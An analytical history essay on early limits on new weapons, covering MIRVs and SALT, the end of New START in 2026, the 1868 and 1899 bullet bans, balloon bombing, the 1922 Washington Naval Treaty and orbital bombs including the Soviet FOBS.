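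Nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a fair offer. Soviet negotiators did not raise MIRVs in the first round of talks, although Smith thought they may have been waiting for the Americans to do so. Kieninger draws on American sources, which contain much less evidence of what Soviet leaders wanted. William Hyland, a close colleague of Kissinger's, later called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision of SALT I and a harmful one. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have overcome Pentagon resistance to a MIRV ban and a tight limit on missile defences, and then won Soviet agreement.

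### What Kissinger knew

On 3 December 1974 Kissinger told reporters, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". Five years later he told senators that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided developing MIRVs.

Krepon disputes that the implications were hard to see. In July 1970 Kissinger sent Nixon a memorandum on the danger to American silos once the Soviet Union had its own MIRVs. Smith's agency had predicted in 1969 that Soviet SS-9 missiles could carry eight warheads each by 1978. Lynn calculated that 400 SS-9s could then aim 3,200 accurate warheads at Minuteman missiles. The House subcommittee had heard similar warnings in public, and noted that even the critics did not doubt that MIRVs would work. Krepon thinks Nixon and Kissinger weighed the risk and accepted it rather than give up the weapon.

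The forecasts were wrong in some details. The Soviet Union never deployed the SS-9 with MIRVs, but put them on newer missiles instead. Kissinger was also right that the United States would still have more warheads when the Interim Agreement expired. But Soviet missiles were bigger and could carry more or heavier warheads once Soviet engineers had mastered MIRVs. According to Kieninger, the Soviet Union was soon adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year.

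By 1973 Kissinger wanted to limit MIRVs. In May he asked Brezhnev to stop testing them on land-based missiles for the rest of the Interim Agreement's term, which would have left the United States with MIRVed land-based missiles and the Soviet Union with none. Brezhnev flatly refused. Kissinger admitted privately that the proposal was so cynical it embarrassed him. It was roughly what he had made sure Moscow would reject in 1970, and he now had less to offer in return.

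### Potter's case for a later ban

Potter called it a myth that a verifiable MIRV ban had become impossible by 1970. He proposed that both countries stop flight-testing land-based MIRVed missiles, even though hundreds were already in service. Armed forces regularly test-fire sample missiles to find faults and the effects of ageing. The US Air Force had launched an average of 43 missiles a year since 1961 to develop and check its ICBMs, and told the Senate that a cut to between five and ten a year would seriously damage its ability to find defects. Potter reasoned that without tests, commanders would lose confidence in their MIRVs and press for single-warhead missiles that they could still test. Each side would only need to watch for tests to verify the ban, without inspecting the other's missiles.

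He left submarine missiles out of the ban because they were less vulnerable and did not give either side the same reason to strike first. He also hoped the Air Force might come to see the ban as protection for its own silos.

The plan was probably weaker than it looked. Both countries could still have flown the same missiles with one warhead, which would have tested everything except the release of additional warheads. Potter reports that the publicly recorded Minuteman III failures came mainly from the guidance computer and the propulsion system, and single-warhead flights would have exposed many such faults. He acknowledges that missiles aimed at cities do not need great accuracy, so a government might keep ageing MIRVs for that purpose. The United States has since kept its nuclear warheads in service for more than thirty years without a test explosion, which suggests that a military can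 stay confident in its weapons through a long test ban.

Even so, Potter was right that deployment did not make verification impossible. By 1974 American negotiators had a way to verify a limit, which was to count every missile of a given type as MIRVed once a country had tested that type with MIRVs. At Vladivostok that November, President Ford and Brezhnev provisionally agreed on 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each side, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the US Senate never approved, adopted the counting rule. Jan Lodal, an analyst whom Potter quotes, pointed out that the high Vladivostok limit made verification easier, because the Soviet Union could not have reached 1,320 before about 1981, even with a crash programme.

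### An unready technology or an unwilling leader

The maturity claim partly fits this case. MIRVs were new and one side was ahead, so there was no stalemate, and no limit followed. Royse's view also fits, because both sides' armed forces thought the weapon extremely useful.

But Müller's reason for waiting, that planners will not give up a weapon until they can fully assess it, does not fit MIRVs well, because American planners had a good idea of what the weapon could do and how the Soviet Union would respond. MIRVs were also easier to control before they were ready, since a ban on tests needed no inspectors. Negotiators who waited for the technology to mature would have lost their simplest way to check compliance.

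The refusal looks more like the bargaining problem in which a country that is ahead expects to gain more from racing than from an equal deal. A deal on unequal terms might have been possible, because each country was ahead in something. The Soviet Union was building missiles quickly and the United States had MIRVs, and Smith thought a halt to MIRV testing was the only thing Moscow might consider a fair exchange for a halt to its missile programme. Nixon never tried this trade. The case is therefore much stronger evidence that a country that is ahead can block an early limit than that an immature technology rules one out.

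### START II

In January 1993 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, which would have eliminated all land-based missiles with more than one warhead. It left MIRVs on submarines, as Potter had suggested sixteen years earlier. Verification was no longer a serious obstacle. Under the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) of 1991, Moscow and Washington had agreed to let inspectors choose a deployed missile and count its warheads. Witnesses in 1969 had thought neither side was likely to accept such inspections.

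MIRVs were mature by any definition by the time of START II. Both countries had deployed them for about twenty years, and negotiators could define and count them. Relations were also better than at any time since 1945. Yet START II never came into force. Russia depended more heavily on land-based missiles and would have had to build many new single-warhead ones to keep up with the United States. Its parliament approved the treaty only in 2000, on conditions that tied it to the survival of the ABM Treaty. Russia abandoned START II in June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect.

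This supports McCloy's fear that a ban would be harder to get later. Alexei Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin, two Russian specialists, give a similar account in a chapter summarised in South Asian Voices' *Review of "The Impact of MIRVs and Counterforce Targeting"*. The reviewer concludes from it that MIRVs are nearly impossible to ban after full testing and deployment, and expects India and Pakistan to follow China in acquiring them. The reviewer also thinks the chapter gives too much weight to the arms race and too little to political decisions. Governments can still reverse course on their own, however. By 2014 the United States had cut every Minuteman III to one warhead, though it kept the ability to put more back. Russia continued to deploy new land-based missiles with MIRVs.

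### The end of New START

The last treaty to limit these forces was New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010. Each side could deploy up to 1,550 strategic warheads on 700 missiles and bombers and carry out up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The treaty allowed MIRVs, but under the warhead limit a country that put more warheads on one missile had to put fewer on others. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and did not resume, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired in February 2026.

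For the first time in decades, the United States and Russia have no agreed limit on their strategic weapons. Two days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while talks began. According to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, Moscow says that it offered to keep to the warhead limits for another year and that Washington did not reply. Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026) quotes Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy in Geneva, as telling the state news agency that the United States wanted to use its "breakaway nuclear capability". He probably meant its ability to load stored warheads back onto missiles that now carry fewer than they could.

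The obstacles to a new treaty are mainly political. President Trump wants China in any agreement, and Beijing refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. The Soviet Union rejected the American freeze proposal of 1964 for a similar reason, as it was then far behind. Russia also wants British and French weapons to count. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

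Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that nobody must ever fight a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force any country to comply.

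## Exploding bullets, bombing from balloons and aircraft carriers, 1868 to 1936

The superpowers had their best chance to ban MIRVs while the weapon was still being tested, but they did not take it. Earlier governments had sometimes restricted weapons at that stage or sooner. In 1868 they banned an exploding bullet that few soldiers had ever fired in battle, in 1899 they banned bombing from the air before anyone had flown an aeroplane, and in 1922 they limited aircraft carriers when only a handful existed.

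### The bullet Russia gave up

In 1863 the Russian army developed a rifle bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, so that marksmen could blow up enemy ammunition wagons from a distance. An 1867 version also exploded in soft targets, including people and horses. According to *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, a note on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu, the Russian government did not want to use this bullet or let another country benefit from it, so it proposed a ban.

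The bullet worked, and hunters had shot large game with explosive bullets since the 1820s. Prussia, Austria, Switzerland and Bavaria had also developed military versions. The bullets fitted ordinary rifles, so an army could add firepower without buying new guns. The inventor of the British version thought every army was bound to adopt something like it. But an ordinary bullet was usually enough to put a man out of action, and the explosion mostly made his wound worse. Russia had issued each soldier only ten of the bullets, for use against wagons, but feared that its men would fire them at people in the heat of battle.

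The tsar's government hoped to settle the matter by letter. Prussia asked instead for a conference on all weapons that caused excessive injury, possibly to make the plan fail. The British government objected to any general rule. Britain had a smaller army than the other great powers, but the government thought the country was at least their equal in wealth and inventiveness, so it expected limits on new weapons to weaken Britain most. It agreed to attend only to discuss explosive bullets.

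Russia first wanted to keep exploding bullets for use against wagons. Delegates considered banning only those that exploded in soft targets, or issuing them only to selected troops, but neither rule would have worked in battle. They settled on a complete ban on explosive and incendiary projectiles under 400 grams. This limit was far above the weight of a rifle bullet but below that of the artillery shells they wanted to keep.

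The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* (online at the International Committee of the Red Cross) applied only to wars between the parties, and it stopped applying once a state outside the agreement joined either side. Britain insisted on this condition, and Russia wanted it too. Nearly all the parties were European, so they remained free to use the bullets in most colonial wars, as Britain wanted. Some historians conclude that the ban was about military advantage and had little to do with humanity, since the 1864 Geneva Convention on wounded soldiers had no such condition. That may go too far, because a state can dislike a weapon and still refuse to give it up against an enemy who might use it.

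The delegates did not try to regulate weapons they could not foresee. Sweden wanted to leave room for "the spirit of invention", and the parties promised only to return to the subject when someone made a precise proposal about a future improvement. They did state a general principle in the preamble, condemning weapons that needlessly aggravated the suffering of disabled men. Watts notes that states have since accepted this principle almost universally without agreeing on exactly what it forbids.

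Armies largely kept the ban on the ground. It broke down in the air during the First World War, when British pilots fired explosive and incendiary bullets at German airships because ordinary bullets made only small holes in the gas bags. In 1923 a commission of jurists proposed allowing the use of such ammunition by or against aircraft, even for parties to the 1868 declaration. Fighter aircraft later carried cannon whose explosive shells weighed much less than 400 grams. The ban therefore lasted only where ordinary bullets were effective enough, as Royse would have expected. The ban is still evidence against the maturity claim, because governments gave up a working weapon that engineers had improved only the year before.

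### From exploding to expanding bullets

By the 1890s European armies had adopted narrow bullets with hard metal jackets. Finabel (2026), an organisation through which European armies cooperate, points out that earlier bullets were soft lead and flattened on impact. The new bullets often passed straight through a body, and British officers in colonial wars complained that wounded opponents kept fighting. In response, the arsenal at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, produced a bullet with some lead exposed at the nose, which spread on impact and made a larger wound.

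A dum-dum bullet did not explode, so it fell outside the 1868 ban. But when members of Parliament raised the matter in 1898, the British government struggled to answer the charge that the bullet broke the spirit of the declaration. Other governments used the same argument at the Hague peace conference of 1899, where they banned bullets that expand or flatten easily in the human body. Britain and the United States voted against the ban. The British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, claimed that a "civilised" soldier stopped when wounded but a "savage" kept charging. There is some evidence that Britain also wanted the bullets for wars in Europe and used the colonial argument as cover. The American delegate, Captain William Crozier, wanted to ban any bullet that injured a man more than necessary to stop him, because inventors could get round a ban on one design by producing another.

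The ban disadvantaged Britain more than any other country, and British commentators suspected that this was why other countries liked it. Yet Britain joined it eight years later, giving notice on 30 August 1907, according to the British foreign ministry's treaty record (FCDO, 1907). Some officers still wanted the bullet, but the government now worried about the damage to its reputation.

Royse's *Aerial Bombardment* (1928) lists the soft-nosed bullet among the ineffective weapons that conferences had managed to abolish, but the British officers who asked for it in the 1890s thought it very effective. Royse called it ineffective with hindsight, and its abolition is better evidence than he allowed that a state can give up a weapon its soldiers value.

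### A five-year ban on bombing

At the same conference, Russia proposed a ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Armies had used balloons mainly for observation. A free balloon drifted with the wind, and its crew could not aim accurately. The delegates first favoured a permanent ban, but Crozier persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that bombs falling at random would hurt bystanders without deciding a battle, whereas a steerable airship might one day drop them at the critical point and shorten the war. The delegates expected such an airship fairly soon.

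In *Declaration (IV,1)*, as reproduced by the Red Cross, the parties agreed not to launch projectiles and explosives from balloons "or by other new methods of a similar nature", which plainly covered aeroplanes when they came. As in 1868, the ban applied only between parties and ended if a country outside the agreement joined the war. Cabinet (2003), an American magazine, notes that the declaration provided for no inspection or enforcement. Inspectors would have added little, since a country under bombardment would know about the violation without them.

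According to the Dutch Treaty Database, the ban on bombing from balloons took effect on 4 September 1900 and lapsed on 4 September 1905. Britain never signed it. Russia and Japan ratified it, and it covered all but the last day of their war, which began in February 1904 and ended with a peace treaty signed on 5 September 1905. Both armies flew observation balloons and neither bombed from them, but neither had an aircraft suited to bombing, so the ban probably didn't prevent any.

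### Why the great powers refused to renew it

By the second Hague conference, in 1907, the French army had a working airship, and Count Zeppelin had flown a larger one in Germany. Belgium proposed to renew the ban. *Peace Conference*, a press cable of 8 August in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, reports that thirty delegations supported Belgium, nine abstained and five voted against, including France and Russia. Germany was among the thirty but would accept the ban only if everyone else did, which French opposition made impossible. Italy proposed instead to allow military balloons if they were steerable and had military crews, and won the vote 21 to 8.

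France, Germany and Italy had each made progress in aeronautics and expected to gain from bombing. Britain, by contrast, had come to support a ban. In 1899 Lord Wolseley, the head of the British Army, had urged it to explore bombing from balloons, because better weapons could make up for small numbers. By 1907 the government worried that aircraft could fly over the navy that protected the country. Its delegate, Lord Reay, argued that land and sea gave armed forces enough room to fight.

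Britain had reasoned this way before. In an introduction to Royse's book, Captain J. O. Fisher of the US Navy recalls that Prime Minister William Pitt paid the American inventor Robert Fulton to develop a submarine in 1804. Earl St Vincent, a British admiral, called Pitt a fool for encouraging a kind of warfare that a country in command of the seas did not need and could only lose from. So a government may support an early limit because it expects the weapon to work well for another country. In 1907, as in the dispute over MIRVs, the obstacle was that the countries making progress expected to do better without a limit.

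The conference did adopt a new declaration, to last until the end of a third peace conference. The First World War prevented that conference from meeting, so the declaration is formally still in force, according to *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*, another note on lagen.nu. Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it. Attempts to make the ban permanent also led the delegates to add the words "by whatever means" to the existing land warfare rule against attacking undefended towns, so that it covered attacks from the air. The rule did not protect defended towns, and in a long war most large cities had some defences.

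### Bombing in two world wars

On 1 November 1911 an Italian pilot, Giulio Gavotti, dropped small bombs on Ottoman positions near Tripoli, in the first bombing raid by aeroplane. Earlier that year the Institute of International Law, a body of leading jurists, had accepted air warfare on condition that it put civilians in no greater danger than war on land or at sea. That condition looked unrealistic within a few years, as all the main belligerents of the First World War bombed enemy cities, and German airships and aeroplanes killed about 1,400 people in Britain. The 1907 declaration did not apply, because neither France nor Germany was a party.

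After the war, the jurists who proposed to allow explosive bullets in the air also drafted wider rules for air warfare, the Hague Rules of 1923. These would have banned bombing meant to terrorise civilians or to destroy private property with no military character, but no government adopted them. In 1932 President Herbert Hoover proposed to abolish bombers. Other governments objected that a country could turn its airliners into bombers, the look-alike problem that Vaynman and Volpe describe. Britain supported restrictions on bombing but wanted to keep some aircraft for policing its empire.

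When war began in September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the belligerents not to bomb civilians. Britain and France promised to attack only military targets, and Germany made a similar promise while bombing Warsaw. British bombers kept to tight restrictions for some months. They then switched to night raids because German fighters shot down too many of them by day, but at night they could seldom find their targets. A government study in August 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it. In February 1942 the British government told its bombers to aim at the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. Allied raids killed tens of thousands of people in Hamburg in July 1943 and perhaps 100,000 in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945.

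British bombers in 1941 could not have complied with a rule requiring them to hit factories and spare the houses around them. For their commanders, it would have amounted to a ban on night bombing at a time when Britain had few other ways to attack Germany.

### Whether a failed rule can still be useful

A 2025 article in the journal *International Affairs* argues that early rules have value even when they fail, because later law builds on them. It examines explosive bullets, aerial bombing and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, and proposes judging each rule both by its effect on the weapon and by its contribution to later rules. Lawyers reason by analogy, so they can use an old ban to argue against a new weapon. States also seldom remove all rules on a weapon once they have begun to regulate it.

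The history of exploding bullets supports this argument well. All three declarations of 1899, on expanding bullets, gas and balloons, cited the 1868 declaration, and opponents of the dum-dum bullet relied on the 1868 wording.

The case is weaker for bombing. The article notes that France justified its first large raid on German factories, in 1915, by saying that they made poison gas. It also notes that the League of Nations invoked the 1923 rules when it condemned the bombing of cities in Spain and China, and that a Tokyo court used them in 1963 to judge the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In 1977 governments finally agreed on treaty rules for air attacks, in a protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

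These examples show that governments felt obliged to explain themselves, not that they held back. France bombed the factories, and nobody stopped the raids on Spain and China. In the seventy years between the 1907 conference and the protocol, bombing killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. Those deaths may have done more than the early declarations to bring about the protocol, and the idea that armies should spare civilians is much older than aircraft. To credit the early rules, a historian would have to show that the protocol would have come later, or been weaker, without them. The article claims only that early rules make later success possible, which is a modest but fair reading of the evidence.

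Better technology may also have helped. By 1977 the United States had used laser-guided bombs in Vietnam, and air forces could attack a bridge or a power station with far less damage to its surroundings. This made it easier for states to accept a rule that they should distinguish between targets. It supports a version of the maturity claim in which states accept a limit once the technology lets them obey it and still fight.

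*Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil 2026) finds that the wording of a rule affects how well it covers later inventions. In an experiment, 450 legal professionals each wrote an opinion on whether a treaty covered a hypothetical new technology. Canfil varied how precise the treaty was, how novel the technology was, and whether the client government wanted permission to use it. When the treaty used broad categories, the lawyers tended to agree that the old rule applied, even when the client would have preferred otherwise. Vague terms produced disputes, and narrow ones left gaps. Canfil finds a similar pattern in treaties on chemical weapons. The Geneva Protocol of 1925, only 350 words long, covered new kinds of gas for five decades, while parties to the 200-page Chemical Weapons Convention had to amend it to cover the Russian nerve agents called novichoks.

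But the lawyers in the experiment were interpreting a treaty already in force. The balloon declaration had the kind of broad wording Canfil recommends, and it lapsed because the leading air powers would not renew it. The ban on expanding bullets described a particular design, as Crozier complained, but it has lasted for more than a century.

Neil Renic, a researcher on the regulation of war, suggests in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* that the best time to act is when a battle-ready version of a weapon seems imminent. The exploding bullet fits his suggestion, since the 1867 version alarmed its own makers, but bombing from the air does not. In 1907 usable airships were close, which made France and Germany less willing to accept a ban.

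### Battleships and carriers in one treaty

A University of Oxford notice for a seminar by Renic distinguishes between rules made before a weapon's first use in battle, those made while it is new and rare, and those made after long and wide use. On 6 February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It capped the total tonnage of capital ships, which were long established, and of aircraft carriers, which were new and rare. Capital ships were battleships and the faster but less heavily armoured battlecruisers.

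| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

With a few exceptions, the five countries also stopped building capital ships for ten years. New ones could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

Battleships were mature in that navies knew how to define and count them, but their design had not reached a plateau. HMS *Dreadnought*, which set the pattern in 1906, displaced about 18,000 tons and carried 12-inch guns. By 1921 American yards were building ships of more than 40,000 tons with 16-inch guns, and Britain was designing ships with 18-inch guns. Nor was there a stalemate, since the United States could afford to outbuild its rivals. It had fifteen capital ships under construction when Secretary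 of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the conference with an offer to scrap them all. But Congress was tired of paying for the race, and Britain and Japan could hardly afford it. As in the bargaining example, the cost of racing made a deal easier to reach.

The treaty is also evidence against Royse's claim that no power had ever voluntarily curbed an effective weapon to its own disadvantage. Most admirals in 1922 considered the battleship their most important weapon, and the United States gave up a likely lead in battleships.

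Japan's share was the hardest to settle. Its naval planners believed that an attacking fleet needed about one and a half times the defender's strength, so they wanted 70% of the American tonnage. That would make the American fleet 1.43 times as large as Japan's, whereas 60% would make it 1.67 times as large. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams and knew that it would accept 60% if it had to. Japan did accept 60%, and in return the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on most of their islands in the western Pacific, so an American fleet would have to fight far from a well-equipped base.

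Countries could check compliance fairly easily without inspectors, because a large warship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign naval attachés could watch. A ship's exact weight was harder to judge, and Japan and Italy both built cruisers over the limit. British dockyard staff discovered that the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* was overweight when it came into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936.

### What the treaty did to carriers

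Carriers had barely seen combat. In July 1918 seven aircraft from HMS *Furious* had bombed a German airship base, but most officers expected carrier aircraft to scout and to help battleships aim their guns. In July 1921 American bombers sank a captured German battleship, the *Ostfriesland*, off Virginia. The ship was at anchor and undefended, so the test did little to show whether aircraft could sink a battleship in combat.

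The negotiators allowed for this uncertainty by setting the ceilings high. The first American carrier, the *Langley*, was a converted coal ship of about 11,500 tons that entered service the month after the treaty was signed. The treaty allowed the United States nearly twelve times that tonnage in carriers. It also classed existing carriers as experimental and let navies replace them at any time. A new carrier could not exceed 27,000 tons, but each country could convert two unfinished or surplus capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons.

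This exception probably hastened the carrier's development. Navies that could not build battleships had money and half-built hulls to spare. The United States converted two battlecruisers into the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, Japan converted two hulls into the *Akagi* and *Kaga*, and Britain and France converted ships of their own. The two American carriers joined the fleet in 1927, and in a 1929 exercise aircraft from the *Saratoga* made a mock surprise attack on the Panama Canal. Officers learned from such exercises that carriers could strike on their own.

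The tonnage ceilings influenced carrier designs. The two conversions officially used 66,000 tons of the American allowance, leaving 69,000. The US Navy planned to divide these among five ships of 13,800 tons each, but the first, the *Ranger*, turned out too small and slow, so it chose larger ships for the next two. The definition of a carrier left out ships of 10,000 tons or less, so Japan began building the *Ryujo* as a ship of about 8,000 tons to take advantage of the gap. A treaty signed in London in 1930 closed it.

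No clause limited the aircraft themselves. They improved quickly in the 1930s, which made a carrier of the same tonnage far more dangerous, much as MIRVed missiles made each launcher more dangerous under SALT I.

### The ships left free and the end of the limits

The Washington treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines. Britain had wanted to abolish submarines, but France refused. The treaty did limit each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, and the five navies soon treated these limits as the standard design and built more than fifty such ships. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruisers further. The London treaty of 1930 set ceilings on cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy would not accept them.

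Fisher also argued in 1928 that limits on warships favoured the country with the most merchant ships, because it could arm them in a war. He meant arming them with guns and torpedoes, but in the Second World War the United States and Britain built dozens of small carriers on merchant hulls, and Japan turned ocean liners into carriers.

Many Japanese officers resented the 60% ratio. After Japan seized Manchuria in 1931, its relations with Britain and the United States worsened, and its government demanded an equal limit. On 29 December 1934 it gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. It walked out of new talks in London in January 1936, and both the Washington and London limits on total tonnage expired on 31 December that year. By then Britain, the United States and France had signed a replacement that restricted the size of ships but not their number. Japan later built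 battleships of more than 60,000 tons. In December 1941 it attacked Pearl Harbor with six carriers, including the *Akagi* and *Kaga*.

The ceilings on carriers and battleships both lasted almost fifteen years and ended on the same day, because Japan no longer accepted an inferior position. If limits on immature weapons were especially fragile, the carrier ceilings should have broken down first. But the carrier ceilings were easier to keep. At the end of 1936 Britain and the United States were still below theirs, and a tighter limit might not have lasted as long.

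## Weapons in orbit, on the seabed and biological weapons

Between 1967 and 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit or on the seabed, and to have no biological weapons. Nobody had yet put nuclear weapons in either place. Several countries had developed biological weapons, but armies had seldom used them, and genetic engineering did not yet exist.

Critics have long objected that these bans were easy because nobody wanted the weapons. The lawyers Firmage and Henry (1975), in *Vladivostok and Beyond*, complained that diplomats had spent their energy banning biological weapons, which they thought unfit for serious use, and keeping weapons off the seabed, where there was "scant evidence that anyone intended deployment". *The Limits of Control* (1983), a critique of American arms control policy, likewise described the space and seabed treaties as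 having only minor relevance to the most pressing nuclear issues. The objection is roughly right about the seabed and partly right about space, but badly wrong about biological weapons.

### What a bomb in orbit would do

A satellite in low orbit travels at about 7.8 kilometres a second. To drop a bomb straight down, its controllers would have to cancel nearly all of that speed, which would take far too much fuel. According to Buono's history of American space policy, *The Province of All Mankind* (2025), an analyst at the Rand Corporation pointed out in the late 1950s that the problem became manageable if the bomb could descend over several thousand miles. A short rocket burn would slow the bomb slightly, and it would fall to a target far ahead.

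Supporters argued that such a bomb could strike within minutes of an order and would be hard for an enemy to destroy. Some thought that a weapon safe from surprise attack would give leaders time to check an alarm before firing. Thomas Schelling accused opponents of "intellectual laziness" for not judging the idea on its merits, since orbiting bombs might make a Soviet surprise attack less likely.

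But a bomb in orbit is seldom within range of its target. The Earth turns 22.5 degrees during a 90-minute orbit, so each pass over the equator falls about 2,500 kilometres west of the one before. A bomb that has just passed its target may need many hours to come back within range, whereas a missile in a silo can reach the same target in about half an hour at any time. A country would need a large fleet to keep one bomb within reach of every important target. The bombs would also be hard to repair, and an enemy could track them.

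American officials saw these drawbacks early. In 1958, nine years before the treaty, two Air Force generals, Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt, asked for immediate research on orbital bombardment. The deputy secretary of defense, Donald Quarles, refused and told the Air Force to leave it out of its plans. The Air Force still began studies with titles such as "Earth Satellite Weapon System".

The technology was nearly ready. In August 1960 the Soviet Union put a 10,000-pound spacecraft carrying dogs and rats into orbit and landed it within seven miles of its target. In September 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, who then held Quarles's old post, said there was little doubt that either superpower could put nuclear weapons in orbit. But he said doing so was "just not a rational military strategy" for the foreseeable future.

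### Agreement without inspectors

Canada proposed a separate ban on nuclear weapons in space in the spring of 1962. A committee of American officials at first advised President Kennedy to oppose it because it included no inspections. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also objected, arguing that orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles and that the Soviet Union could develop one in secret while the United States held back. Kennedy asked whether each side could simply watch the other, and that October he approved a ban in the form of a declaration.

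Moscow first demanded that the United States also give up its foreign bases, but dropped the demand after the 1963 test ban. On 17 October 1963 the UN General Assembly unanimously called on all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of orbit and off celestial bodies. The United States supported the resolution because it judged that its tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*.

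Both governments gained something from the ban besides safety from each other's bombs. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences paper *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* argues that Kennedy wanted to avoid the political trouble of Soviet nuclear weapons constantly passing overhead. Buono writes that Washington wanted the world to distinguish spy satellites from weapons, and that Moscow stopped objecting to them in 1963, as its own spy satellites became useful. An early limit on one use of a technology may therefore be easier to accept if it protects another use that both sides value.

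The Outer Space Treaty made the declaration binding. Governments signed the treaty on 27 January 1967, and it took effect that October. Under Article IV, the parties may not place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth or station them in space in any other way. They also may not build military bases or test weapons on the Moon.

The treaty does not let a party inspect another's satellites. According to The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?*, American negotiators had instructions to abandon the talks if access to satellites became a requirement. The Joint Chiefs warned in September 1966 that the United States could not tell whether a satellite carried a nuclear weapon. Other officials accepted that a few bombs might escape notice but argued that these would not upset the strategic balance. A force large enough to matter, they said, would need many launches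 and a support network that the United States could see.

The ban also closed off nuclear-armed missile defences in orbit, an option the American military wanted to keep. The Joint Chiefs had sought a loophole for them in the 1963 declaration. The 1967 treaty named nuclear weapons explicitly, and when the press reported that June that the Pentagon was planning such a system, the State Department concluded that it would violate the treaty.

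### The missile that stopped short of a full orbit

On 3 November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect, McNamara announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a "fractional orbital bombardment system", or FOBS. Time's *The Space Bomb* reported that American experts had tracked eleven test launches since September 1966, each meant to bring its payload down in less than one orbit.

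As McNamara (1967) explained in *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, an ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 1,300 kilometres, while a FOBS missile would enter orbit at about 160 kilometres. The lower path hides it behind the curve of the Earth for longer. A radar on the ground can see an object at height *h* from a distance along the surface of at most

*d* = *R* × arccos(*R* / (*R* + *h*)),

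where *R* is the Earth's radius, about 6,370 kilometres, and the angle is in radians. The formula gives about 3,800 kilometres for an ordinary missile at the top of its path, but only about 1,400 kilometres for a FOBS missile, which would cover that distance in about three minutes. FOBS could also approach from the south, while the main American warning radars in Alaska, Greenland and England faced north.

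McNamara thought the Soviet Union would give up too much explosive power and accuracy for this surprise. He put the warhead at one to three megatons, a fraction of what the same rocket could carry as an ordinary missile, and said it would be too inaccurate to destroy missile silos. Its most likely targets were bomber bases, because bombers needed about 15 minutes' warning to escape. The United States had considered and rejected the same idea some years earlier. It was also introducing new over-the-horizon radars that could detect a FOBS launch.

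White House staff disagreed about how much the weapon mattered. Robert Ginsburgh argued in *Further Thoughts on FOBS*, a 1967 memo in the LBJ Library, that the Soviet decision was "not militarily irrational". He imagined the Soviet Union launching one FOBS missile every two minutes for about 35 minutes, so that nuclear explosions overhead would keep American missiles in their silos until ordinary Soviet missiles could take over. Spurgeon Keeny replied that keeping this up for the ten hours Soviet bombers needed to arrive would use up much of the Soviet missile force, while American bombers and submarines struck back.

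They also disagreed about the new radars, which had detected 13 of 18 launches of a similar missile in night tests. Ginsburgh considered this too few, but an attack would involve many launches. If each had an independent 5 in 18 chance of escaping notice, the chance that five would all escape would be about one in 600. The real chance could be higher, because the same atmospheric conditions might hide several launches at once.

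Officials also disagreed about whether FOBS broke the treaty. McNamara said it did not, because the missile would not complete an orbit. Edward Welsh, who ran the government's space council, objected that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it has the height and speed to go all the way round, even if someone brings it down sooner. Keeny thought Welsh had a point about the physics but not about the treaty. He thought the drafters had meant to stop countries from stationing bombs overhead in peacetime, and that in any case nobody had evidence that the test vehicles carried nuclear warheads. The State Department told its embassies that even a test with a live warhead would be legal.

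Welsh was right about orbital mechanics, and Article IV does not mention a full orbit. The Space Review attributes the lenient reading partly to the United States' need for Soviet help to finish the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The Soviet Union deployed 18 FOBS missiles from 1969 but kept them on the ground and never put a nuclear warhead in orbit. The treaty may have restrained it, but McNamara had pointed out that circling the Earth several times would only expose the weapon and give more warning. By the early 1970s American satellites could detect missile launches almost anywhere, so FOBS had lost most of its surprise. The two governments agreed to ban FOBS in SALT II, and although that treaty was never ratified, the Soviet Union retired the last missiles in 1983.

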